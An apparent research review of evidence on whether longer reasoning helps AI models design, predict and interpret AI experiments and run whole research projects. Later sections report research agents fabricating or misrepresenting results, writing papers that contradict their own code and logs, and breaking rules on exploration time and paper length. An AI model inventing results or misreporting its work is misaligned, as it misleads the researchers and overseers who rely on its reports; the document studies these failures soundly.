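Each habit could plausibly save computing time. In the example with nine languages, a Researcher might predict that repeating the Zulu text five times will lower the average loss by 0.05, and decide to stop if the loss on Zulu is no better than before when a third of the training is done. If the prediction fails, the Researcher learns that its understanding of the problem is wrong. If the stopping condition applies, it saves two-thirds of the experiment's computing time. Without a condition fixed in advance, it is easy to let a disappointing experiment continue in the hope that it will recover.

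The cancellation rates fit this account. Opus 5 cancelled about 1% of its proposed experiments at low and medium effort, 6% at max and 15% under Super-Think. The best human experts cancelled 11%. These experts also tended to change one thing per experiment, which makes it easier to see that an idea isn't working. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment and usually cancelled only when the software broke.

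But cancelling experiments can't explain all of the benefit of longer reasoning. Opus 5's multiplier rose by two-thirds between low and medium effort, while its cancellations hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cancelled only one experiment in about seven runs and still reached a multiplier of 1.60. A Researcher has less reason to cancel experiments if it chooses good ones to begin with.

Super-Think changed more than the length of the reasoning. In the ordinary scaffold, the Researcher can sleep until an experiment finishes. Under Super-Think, it often has to keep running during the experiment, so it can monitor the results and cancel the experiment. Some of the benefit may therefore come from closer supervision. The wider reading also matters, because it brings in information the model didn't already have. The comparison between low, medium and max effort has the same weakness to a lesser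 degree, since all the versions could search the web.

Access to new information may explain why forcing Opus 5 to continue didn't hurt its performance, though doing the same to Ghosal and colleagues' small models eventually hurt theirs. The small models could only go over the same material, while Opus 5 could read another paper, look at a training curve or plan its next experiment.

The transcripts can't show which habit made the difference. A simple test would be to instruct Opus 5 at medium effort to write down predictions and stopping conditions before every experiment. If it then did as well as it does at max effort, much of the benefit of longer reasoning would come from a routine that developers could add to the instructions, which would cost far less than running the model at max effort.

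### What happened when the score was hidden

All of these gains occurred on tasks with an unusually helpful score. Scoring a submission typically takes less than ten minutes, gives nearly the same result each time, and uses validation data of the same kind as the final test. A Researcher usually learns that an idea is bad soon after the experiment ends. This makes TasteVal more like programming with tests than like most research, where people often have to invent their own measure of progress and may choose a poor one.

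To see how much the score matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks. They removed the Researcher's access to the validation data, validation scores and scoring code. They told it that a score existed but not how the Coder would calculate it.

| Model | Multiplier with visible score (95% interval) | Multiplier with hidden score (95% interval) | Share of the multiplier kept (95% interval) |
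|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, max effort | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |

Hiding the score roughly halved both multipliers. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, but we would expect some loss of efficiency. The estimated loss for Opus 5 is about as large as the difference between max and low effort in the main test. The hidden-score multipliers may also understate how well models compare with people, because the experts could see the score and might have done worse without it.

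Both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often assembled them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real scores poorly. Choosing a good substitute for a missing score is a clear example of research judgment, and Opus 5 seems to have been better at it.

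Opus 5 ran only at max effort in this experiment, so we don't know whether longer reasoning would have helped more or less than usual. It might help more, because the Researcher has the extra problem of working out what the hidden data probably look like before it runs anything. A few thousand more tokens of reasoning about that could improve every later experiment.

Longer reasoning might also help less, because a Researcher that guesses wrong about the hidden data gets no signal of its mistake and can use the rest of its budget improving the wrong thing. Longer reasoning often doesn't correct consistent errors like this. Running Opus 5 at low effort on the same four tasks would be a first test, although four tasks would probably be too few to measure the difference well.

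### Optimisation and invention

A sceptic could object that TasteVal measures optimisation, and that calling this research taste overstates the models' ability. The Researcher receives a fixed problem and a number to improve, and adjusts its approach until the number stops improving. Many people associate research taste with finding a problem that others have overlooked or seeing why a standard method is wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn's labels for the submissions partly support the objection.

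They examined 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, with runs chosen to cover good and bad results. Claude Fable 5 searched the literature for each one and assigned it to one of four classes. The experts' own submissions went through the same process:

| Class | Meaning | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings | 20% |
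| Composed | Combines published components in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published component | 8% |
| Invented | Contains a component that doesn't exist in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including ideas that failed. Most submissions were tuned versions of existing recipes in runs with a multiplier below 0.5, and new combinations in runs above that level. Models released before GPT-5.6 Sol rarely made structural changes, doing so in no more than one submission in 30.

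The experts didn't invent anything either, though their result is less informative because there were only 24 of them. If one expert in ten would normally invent something, a group that size would still invent nothing about 8% of the time. But the result suggests that a task with 40 hours, a single chip and a score to improve may simply reward good combinations of known methods. So the models' failure to invent anything is weak evidence that they can't.

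This limits what we can conclude from the effort comparison. Opus 5 became more efficient at a kind of research in which recombining published methods works well, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not report how its submissions at low, medium and max effort divided among the four classes. If the share of structural changes rose with effort, that would suggest that longer reasoning helps models move beyond published methods. An unchanged share would suggest that it mainly helps them choose among those methods and waste less time.

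This skill is not trivial, though the objection could be read that way. Older models such as o1 often failed to improve much on their first working solution and fell back on trying different settings. After 30 hours of computing, 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Much of what experts do with an experimental budget is decide which combination to try next and when to give up on it. Such decisions can reasonably be called judgment about experiments, which is close to Jaffe and Sherburn's narrower term, "experimental research taste."

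The TasteVal researchers acknowledge that their tasks are easier to check and much smaller than the work at leading AI companies. Training a frontier model requires far more than one chip, as well as running many experiments at once and coordinating with other people or agents. They also say that recent progress on TasteVal has come from shallow and moderate optimisation, and that it may slow if further gains require original ideas. The setup could also understate models' ability, because the researchers did little to improve the scaffolds and used the same Coder for every model.

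The largest omission is the choice of problem, since every Researcher, at every effort level, started with one that Jaffe and Sherburn had already judged realistic and solvable within the budget.

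## Does longer reasoning help models predict and interpret results?

Longer reasoning helps the strongest current models predict the results of AI experiments, but records of earlier experiments help much more. The evidence on interpreting results is more indirect and less encouraging. At max effort, one leading model still rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Some models from 2025 relied more on misleading information the longer they reasoned.

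### How well models predict experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately from the rest of TasteVal, their benchmark of experiment design. They asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four of their tasks. For each prediction, they gave the model descriptions of the task and the experiment, plus the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores.

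Different tasks have different scales, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared each error with how much scores usually moved. Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted score, $y$ the actual score and $D$ the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. The scaled error is then

$$\min\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{D},\,2\right).$$

If scores in a run have been changing by 0.10 on average and a prediction is off by 0.05, the scaled error is 0.5. The cap of 2 keeps a few very inaccurate predictions from dominating the average error.

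Always predicting the run's most recent score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting its best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because repeating the same experiment gives a different score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this noise floor at 0.211 by running 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The true floor is probably a little higher, since the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description.

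Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts the best error at about 0.41. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, while the compute multiplier of leading models has recently doubled every three months. Better prediction therefore probably explains only a small part of the recent improvement in experiment design. The test compares different models without varying their effort, so it can't show whether longer reasoning would reduce the error.

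### Effort comparisons on AI experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) varied reasoning effort. Three models proposed and implemented changes to working solutions for eight small machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. This produced 269 usable ideas with measured results. Five models predicted each new score from the task description, the existing code, the idea and the exact code change.

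The main measure is $R^2$, the squared correlation between the predicted and actual changes. It is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for predictions that rise exactly in line with the results. If predictions and results follow bell curves, an agent that runs only its top-ranked idea can expect a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's advantage over an average idea. The last two columns of the table apply this formula.

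| Model | $R^2$ at low effort | $R^2$ at max effort | Share of the best idea's advantage, low | Share, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 59% | 70% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.38 | 53% | 62% |

Longer reasoning made little difference to two openly available models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which reached only 0.18 and 0.13 at max effort. The stronger models' error bars overlap between effort levels, but Bansal and colleagues found that the gain from the lowest level to the highest was clearly above zero for Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5. The effect is probably real, because all three stronger models improved by similar amounts.

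The best possible score for these models is unknown because the researchers ran each idea only once. If luck accounted for a fifth of the variation in results, a perfect predictor would score 0.80, and Opus 5.5's score would be about 61% of that. The test may also be easier than a real research decision. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, while an agent choosing its next experiment has to compare ideas that all look promising.

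Opus 5.5 still made large mistakes at max effort. For example, Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large weights in the dog breed classifier and expected it to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a drop, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. All five models tended to underestimate large changes. For a change of 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2.

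### Past results compared with longer reasoning

The gain was smaller in a second comparison of effort levels. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Opus 5 to predict how 160 changes would affect the training of a small language model. The instructions ruled out tools and web searches, so extra effort could only add reasoning. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the results matches the actual order and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

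| Opus 5's effort | Past experiments in the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 0.61 |
| Max | None | 0.65 |
| Low | 320 | 0.89 |

With 160 experiments, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gain from longer reasoning could easily be due to chance. The gain from past results is far too large to be due to chance. With the records in the prompt, Opus 5 scored 0.90 at high effort, almost the same as at low effort, so longer reasoning seems to have added little even when the model had good evidence to work with.

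A much simpler method also beat Opus 5 at max effort when Opus 5 had no records. The simpler method predicted the median result of the most similar past experiments, and its rank correlation was 0.78. But when Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same records, Opus 5 did better, so it was doing more than looking up similar cases. Opus 5 could also use results from other projects. Its average correlation on one training setup rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when it was given records from four others.

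Opus 5 did worse without records mostly because it didn't know how this particular model responds to changes, and reasoning can't supply that knowledge. Its predictions of loss were off by 0.029 on average, too much to be explained by noise, since loss varied by only about 0.005 when the researchers repeated the unchanged recipe with new seeds. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, found a related pattern across models. Increasing effort from medium to high raised world knowledge scores about half as much as logical reasoning scores.

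Even a small improvement in prediction may be worth paying for. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring 16 candidate experiments with Opus 5 at high effort costs about $6.30, compared with about $127 to run one typical experiment. If max effort cost three times as much as high effort, scoring all 16 would cost less than a sixth as much as running one experiment.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasts of world events also provide evidence about prediction, although they test different knowledge. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time while agents forecast the answers to 330 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, and its top answer was correct 25% of the time. Across five effort levels, its accuracy rose with effort up to high but did not improve further at xhigh. Agents could search the news without limit, so some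 of the gain may have come from extra reading.

GPT-5.5 was often overconfident even at its highest effort setting. It gave at least a 50% probability to its top answer in 27% of cases where that answer was wrong. Goel and colleagues also saw agents treat conclusions in their earlier notes as established facts, which led to more overconfident mistakes. An agent that keeps notes on months of experiments could make the same error.

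A fixed procedure may provide some of the benefit of longer reasoning. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 at three effort levels on 90 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. An agent that searched the web and weighed the evidence informally did much worse at low effort, while one that followed a fixed procedure did about equally well at every level.

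The procedure starts with a probability $p_0$ from a simple quantitative model, such as the usual size of a stock's daily movements. The agent then lists developments that the model leaves out and gives each one a multiplier $m_i$. The final odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\prod_i m_i.$$

If the starting probability is 40% and a piece of news multiplies the odds by 1.5, the odds rise from 2:3 to 1:1 and the forecast becomes 50%. The agent also has to check that it isn't counting the same evidence twice. A model might do some of this unprompted at high effort, but it benefits from explicit instructions at low effort.

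The same could be true of experiments. A developer could tell an agent to start with the average result of similar past experiments and then adjust for what is different about the new one. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that starting from that average would help, if the developer has kept records of those experiments.

### Telling a real gain from luck

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at deciding whether an experiment's result meant anything. In the runs they read, the strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

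Fable 5.1 was running at max effort, so a large reasoning budget wasn't enough to produce the habit of repeating runs. Skipping the repeats may have been partly sensible, because each repeat used some of the 40 hours of computing time and TasteVal's scoring is unusually reliable. But luck in training still affected the scores. With a noise floor of 0.211, a single score typically differs from its long-run average by about a fifth of the usual change between experiments. When an agent compares two single runs, luck affects both, so the typical error in the difference is about 0.3 of the usual change (0.211 × √2).

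When Jaffe and Sherburn had one agent both design and program the experiments, it was slightly more likely to pursue random fluctuations in the validation score. TasteVal limits the harm with a final test on fresh data, but a long research project may have no such test until the end.

### A gain of 0.4 points

Suppose an agent trains a model once with its usual method and once with a new one, and the new method scores 0.4 points higher on a mathematics test. Scores from repeated runs of either method have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. These numbers are realistic, since Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points when they trained a small model on mathematics 21 times with the same recipe.

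The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.71.$$

The observed gain is only 0.57 of that, so a new method with no effect would show a gain at least this large about 29% of the time. A model can work this out in a few hundred tokens, and should do so before planning more experiments.

Longer reasoning can uncover other problems. For example, the agent may have tried ten changes and noticed only the best. If the usual method's average is already known from many runs, a single useless change has a 21% chance of showing a gain of 0.4 or more, but the best of ten useless changes has a 91% chance. The agent can also check its logs to see whether the new run trained longer, or whether the gain came from the kinds of problems the change was meant to help with.

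Knowledge of similar changes helps too. Suppose that the true effects of such changes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best estimate of the new method's true effect is then

$$0.4\times\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.71^2}\approx 0.13,$$

and the probability that the method helps at all is about 63%. If the agent has no more evidence, it should stay at 63% however long it reasons. An agent that argues itself up to 95% by thinking of reasons why the method ought to work has become less accurate.

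Only more runs can move the estimate much further. The table shows how quickly they rule out luck:

| Runs of each method | Standard error of the difference | Chance that a useless method looks at least 0.4 points better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 12 | 0.20 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.2% |

An agent would need about 25 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points at the usual 5% significance level. If each run took an hour, those runs would exceed TasteVal's whole budget.

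Good reasoning can reduce the number of runs a test needs. The agent could give both methods the same seeds and training data in the same order, so that some of the luck affects both equally. If this made the paired scores correlate at 0.8, about five pairs of runs would be enough. The agent can also consider whether it needs the answer. If the new method needs no extra compute and is easy to remove later, the agent could keep it at 63%. If the method doubles the training time, more runs are probably worthwhile.

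An agent that has never repeated a run, and has no records from anyone who did, can only guess that the scores vary by 0.5. This is why the experts' first experiment was so useful. Their rule of ignoring any gain smaller than the variation is crude, though. In this example, after a single comparison, it would reject a method with a true gain of 0.4 points 56% of the time and accept a useless one 24% of the time. A model could improve on the rule by reasoning carefully about the consequences of each mistake, but it would have to measure the variation first.

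### Misleading features and worse predictions

Longer reasoning can make a model's interpretation worse when a wrong explanation sounds plausible. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this happens in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the task closest to research, nine models used data from 500 real students to predict grades on a scale from 0 to 10. The data included facts such as study hours, sleep hours and stress level. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with grades, while several of the other facts had little or no relationship with them.

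The researchers varied how much the models reasoned with token budgets and phrases such as "think harder", or with the built-in effort setting for OpenAI's models. They measured accuracy by root mean square error, and counted a model as worse only if this error rose by more than 0.05 grade points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Some of the declines could therefore be small in practice.

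With no example students in the prompt, the results differed between models:

| Effect of longer reasoning on grade predictions | Models |
|---|---|
| Consistently worse | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini |
| Partly worse | DeepSeek R1 |
| Flat or inconsistent | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3 |
| Better | Qwen3-32B |

Gema and colleagues examined which facts about students affected Opus 4's predictions of their grades. Without reasoning, the predictions relied only slightly too much on the wrong facts. As the model reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. It is easy to explain poor grades by tiredness and anxiety, and the model had no data to test that explanation against.

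Adding 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades to the prompt largely fixed the problem. Every model's error fell, and Opus 4's predictions followed study hours more closely at every reasoning budget. The models often looked for the most similar students among the examples and based their predictions on them. Results from past experiments helped Opus 5 in a similar way in Wang and colleagues' study.

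Irrelevant details had a similar effect in a simpler task. Gema and colleagues asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added unrelated mathematical statements. Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with long reasoning. The researchers also compared five answers to each question without setting the reasoning length. With five distracting statements, R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. This second result is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, since a model may write more when it is already confused.

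Some questions that resembled well-known problems also misled models. One question stated that in a room of $n$ people there was a 50.7% chance that two shared a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models tended to start solving the birthday problem instead. A research agent could similarly attribute a strange result to a well-known effect and explain it at length without checking whether the explanation applies.

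These tasks show that longer reasoning can do harm, but they are weak evidence of how often it does because Gema and colleagues designed them to produce failures. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on the standard arithmetic tests they tried. When models chose their own reasoning length on the grades task, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

All nine models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. In Bansal and colleagues' test, three leading 2026 models made better numerical predictions with more effort and the other two changed little, which gives some reason for optimism. But that test used experiments rather than misleading facts about students, so it doesn't show that the problem has gone away. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) still found that extended reasoning was associated with models abandoning correct answers.

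### Judging arguments

Interpreting a result also involves deciding whether an argument supports its conclusion. For example, an experiment may show that a safety method works on today's models, but researchers still have to argue about whether it will work on more capable ones. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure of this kind of reasoning, developed with Anthropic, that uses questions in areas such as philosophy and AI safety where nobody can easily check the final answer.

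Sixty percent of the index score depends on how well a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments match experts' ratings. The rest depends on whether the model's beliefs are logically consistent and whether it can answer difficult questions about decision theory. Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6 out of 100. The estimated ceiling is about 91 rather than 100, mainly because experts disagree about arguments. Epoch AI also reports scores on the argument test separately and puts the ceiling for that test at about 85.

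The index can't show whether longer reasoning helped, because every model ran at maximum effort. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier version of the argument test to compare several 2025 models with reasoning on and off. The models rated critiques of the same text. The error measures how often they put two critiques in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the expert considered far apart. Random ratings have an error of 0.173.

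| Model | Error without reasoning | Error with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

The average change across these six models is zero. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, but a gain as large as those in mathematics would have been obvious. Cooper and colleagues suspect that reasoning skills learned on mathematics and programming don't transfer well to arguments like these.

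One of Opus 4's largest mistakes shows that a model can notice the decisive point and still reach the wrong conclusion. Opus 4 was rating a critique of an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from two facts, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. According to the critique, the first statement already contains a moral claim. This objection fails because the statement only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three experts rated the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Opus 4 noticed that the statement describes a belief, but still argued that it contained a hidden moral claim and gave the critique 0.9.

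Cooper and colleagues found that models reasoned more thoroughly, and avoided some of these failures, when the prompt included examples of rated critiques.

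## What do agents do with large budgets on whole research projects?

Large budgets have not yet led to good research when agents had to make every decision. In tests from 2026, agents handled the programming well but ran weak experiments and dropped their most ambitious ideas early. Two agents spent less than half of their money. Agents did much better on a problem with an automatic score, beating human researchers. None of these tests varied the length of reasoning alone, so they can't isolate its effect.

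### Two questions from unpublished papers

If a research question already has a published answer, an agent might find it online or remember it from training. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues avoided this problem by using two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper. A researcher from each human team then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

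One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its parameters directly. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm also had to ignore harmless changes in the data.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 at extra-high effort in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credit for computing, and full web access. Each could also delegate work to other agents, request AI reviews of its drafts, and check how much time and money it had left.

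| Reviewer's score | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections, but the agents did some things well. The reviewers were impressed by the literature searches and found the first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents also used hundreds of hours of chip time on experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met. Nine of the eleven coauthors who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

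The agents mostly went wrong when their first ideas failed. The alarm agent tried six statistics based on the model's inner workings, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found that its experiments were bizarre and that its conclusions depended on choices made after seeing the results.

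Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, the surveyed coauthors gave a median probability of 30% that an agent's paper would earn a weak accept or better. If each paper independently had a 30% chance, both would fail 49% of the time. The very low scores and the reviewers' reasons are therefore more informative than the number of rejections.

The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which might have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may be biased too, since some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace.

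### Where the time and money went

The personality agent spent just over a third of its $3,000, and the alarm agent spent about 41% of its budget. Both used a much larger share of their time than of their money, but made their most important decisions near the start. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline.

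Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in pilot runs, so they had added a rule against it. An agent couldn't start writing its paper for 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. The rule didn't solve the problem, which was one of five kinds of failure in the logs:

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment about the standard for good research | Rejected hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as findings |
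| Little creativity when a design ran into trouble | Answered criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats |
| Poor backtracking | Reran experiments and added checks, but never restarted the project with a new approach |
| Poor sense of time and money | Rushed the early exploration and left most of the money unspent |
| Drift from instructions | Broke the rules on exploration time and the limit on the paper's length |

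Unspent money isn't always a sign of bad judgment, because an agent with no promising experiments left should stop. But the reviewers objected that the tests were too small and the data too artificial, and the agents could have used the remaining money to address both problems.

The agents sent their drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews identified many of the faults that Africa and Nguyen later raised, but they listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

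The reviewing agent rejected both papers, though it was too generous and mostly called them weak rejects. This is some evidence against the idea that models judge research badly because they can't recognise bad work. The harder part may be deciding what to do after a rejection. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Neither project succeeded with extra time. At the original 120-hour deadline, both agents had rated their own drafts below the standard for acceptance and listed the experiments they would run next. Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours. The personality agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method on three chips, and the method failed. The alarm agent finished with another weak reject from its own reviewer.

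The instructions required a paper, which may have made things worse. An agent allowed to report "no useful result yet" might not have turned six failed attempts into a general claim. But the alarm agent had enough time and money to try something else first.

### A second model and scaffold

The scaffold may have held the agents back, and two-thirds of the surveyed coauthors thought it could explain a failed run. OpenClaw had a bug that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. The team's workaround restarted the agent with its files and a short summary of the error, so the agent lost some of its memory of the work. This happened 14 times in the alarm project and five times in the personality project. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because both papers had the same faults, but two projects are too few to be sure.

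They therefore repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's programming agent, with the same limits on time and money. If the agent stopped early, the new scaffold obtained a review of the agent's paper and had the agent continue working.

This time the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out different hypotheses before testing one on a larger scale, which left a few hundred dollars for writing. The experiments were still too small, and the paper made no new contribution. The agent did improve on the earlier run by finding a dataset that had changed naturally, whereas the Opus agent had mostly created artificial changes.

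A better scaffold can evidently stop an agent from quitting early, but it is much less clear that one can make the agent divide its budget sensibly between exploring ideas and testing the best one. But this was one run on one question, and the team spent less time refining the Codex scaffold than the first one. A scaffold that reserved part of the budget for a large final test might have produced a better paper.

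Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold and fix the agents' research habits, using the logs from their pilot runs. It repeated one of the agents' mistakes by basing broad changes on a single run, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems.

Newer models might do better on the same questions, since Opus 5.5 was far more efficient than Opus 4.8 on TasteVal. But in the Epoch AI report *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen also concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

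### Pilot runs without reasoning

The closest thing to an effort comparison on these projects came from the pilots, where Opus 4.8 worked on the same two questions without reasoning. Those agents skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. They made the same basic mistakes as the agents in the main runs.

Kirgis and colleagues tentatively conclude that more reasoning per model call might improve the results, while more days or money wouldn't change them much. The first claim is plausible, but they also revised the scaffold between the pilots and the main runs, which may explain some of the improvement. Nobody outside the team graded the pilot papers, either. The improvements the team describes are in reading and writing, and the failures of judgment remained.

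The agents often timed out in trial runs at max effort, so the team chose extra-high effort for the final projects and didn't establish what happens at max.

A larger budget doesn't necessarily mean longer reasoning either, because the $3,000 also paid for reading papers, writing code, checking on experiments and revising drafts.

### 117 papers on small budgets

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested many more projects on much smaller budgets. Its scaffold, ResearchArena, gave an agent a broad topic, such as computer vision or operating system design, and brief guidelines for each stage of research. The agent had to find its own question, design and run the experiments, and write the paper. Three agents worked on 13 topics three times each, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

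The researchers scored the papers in two ways. An automatic reviewer read only the text, and then three AI agents reviewed each paper with access to the code and experiment logs. The researchers also inspected every paper and its files themselves.

| Measure | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
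| Score with code and logs (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that didn't match their own results or code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with too few or too limited experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Hours per project | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Judging from the text alone, the automatic reviewer scored Claude Code's papers about as high as the average human submission to ICLR, another leading AI conference, where the average was 5.42. But the reviewer was bad at telling good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers put them 1.52 points apart. After examining the files, Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

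Fabrication was a much bigger problem here than in the longer projects. Kimi Code sometimes invented results, and Claude Code occasionally did so when an experiment failed. In the longer projects, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent made up or misrepresented a result, but the lead agent, which had been told to check the helpers' work, caught all five. Those projects used a newer model, a different scaffold and a larger budget, any of which could explain the improvement.

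#### Faster chips, no better papers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether computing power limited the agents by having Codex repeat the eight topics that need specialised chips, using Nvidia's H100 instead of the less powerful A6000. The average score with code and logs fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They conclude that the agent was limited by its skill at designing experiments rather than by its computing power.

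The drop itself could easily be chance. Codex's scores from the text alone had a standard deviation of 0.85. If the scores with code and logs varied as much, and each average covers 24 papers, the difference has a standard error of

$$0.85\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{24}+\frac{1}{24}}\approx 0.25.$$

The 95% interval would then run from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of about 0.2. That would rule out a large benefit from the faster chips, at least for Codex.

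More experiments might still have helped. Codex planned the fewest of the three agents, an average of 5.7 per project, and reviewers often faulted its papers for being small pilot studies. A faster chip can't fix that unless the agent plans a larger study. Similarly, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' projects left money unspent that they could have used to answer the reviewers' objections.

Spending more per paper doesn't seem to be enough to produce better papers either. Zhang and colleagues ran the same automatic reviewer on 102 papers from FARS, a research system built by the company Analemma. FARS reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper, more than 100 times as much as ResearchArena, but its papers scored 5.06 on average, between the averages for Claude Code and Codex. This is only a rough comparison because the systems differ in many ways and the reviewer is unreliable.

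### A problem with a score

Agents made far better use of a large budget when they could measure their progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of Anthropic's agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

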